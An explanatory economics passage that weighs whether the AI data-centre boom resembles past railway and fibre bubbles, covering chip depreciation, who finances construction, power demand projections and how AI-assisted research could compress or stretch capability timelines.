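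The short life of chips also weakens the argument that a crash would leave something useful behind. Goswami thinks AI infrastructure will probably outlast the firms that paid for it, as railways and fibre did. But at Google, only about a third of the spending goes into buildings. The next owner of a failed data centre would get a building and a power connection, but might have to replace most of the equipment within a few years.

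Large, profitable companies are paying for much of the construction, which makes some of the survivors easier to predict. Google and Microsoft could survive a delay that would ruin a company like Webvan. They would have far more cash if they stopped building, but their suppliers would then suffer. OpenAI and smaller data-centre companies still need outside money. Goswami compares OpenAI and Anthropic to the telephone companies that borrowed to lay fibre, though Anthropic has since raised about $81 billion by selling shares, and it never has to repay that money.

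This difference from earlier booms is shrinking. In July Goswami wrote that Google and Meta were paying for AI entirely from their operating cash flow. By the third quarter Google, Meta and Amazon were spending more than their businesses brought in, so they had to use savings or borrow. William Quinn, a historian of bubbles, told Harford that a crash does limited damage when banks have stayed out of the boom, but that is less reassuring if lenders fund more of the spending.

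Software spreads faster than railways or electric motors because a company can start using it without rebuilding anything. Simple uses of AI, such as drafting letters or writing code, should therefore arrive sooner. Winners are harder to predict, because customers can also leave easily. But data centres still need power stations and grid connections. The IEA projects that data centres' electricity use will rise from 485 TWh in 2025 to 950 TWh in 2030. Supplying the increase would take about 53 large reactors running continuously, or the equivalent from other sources. Delays in building that capacity would slow AI no matter how quickly customers signed up.

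The least familiar difference is that AI may speed up its own development. Even a small effect would make dates very uncertain. Suppose AI's abilities double every seven months, as the expert panel's forecast for software tasks implied. Ten doublings would then take just under six years. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, because AI was helping with the research, all ten would take less than four years. If each took 10% longer, because the easy improvements had run out, they would take more than nine. All three paths would look almost the same at first, since the second doubling would take between 6.3 and 7.7 months.
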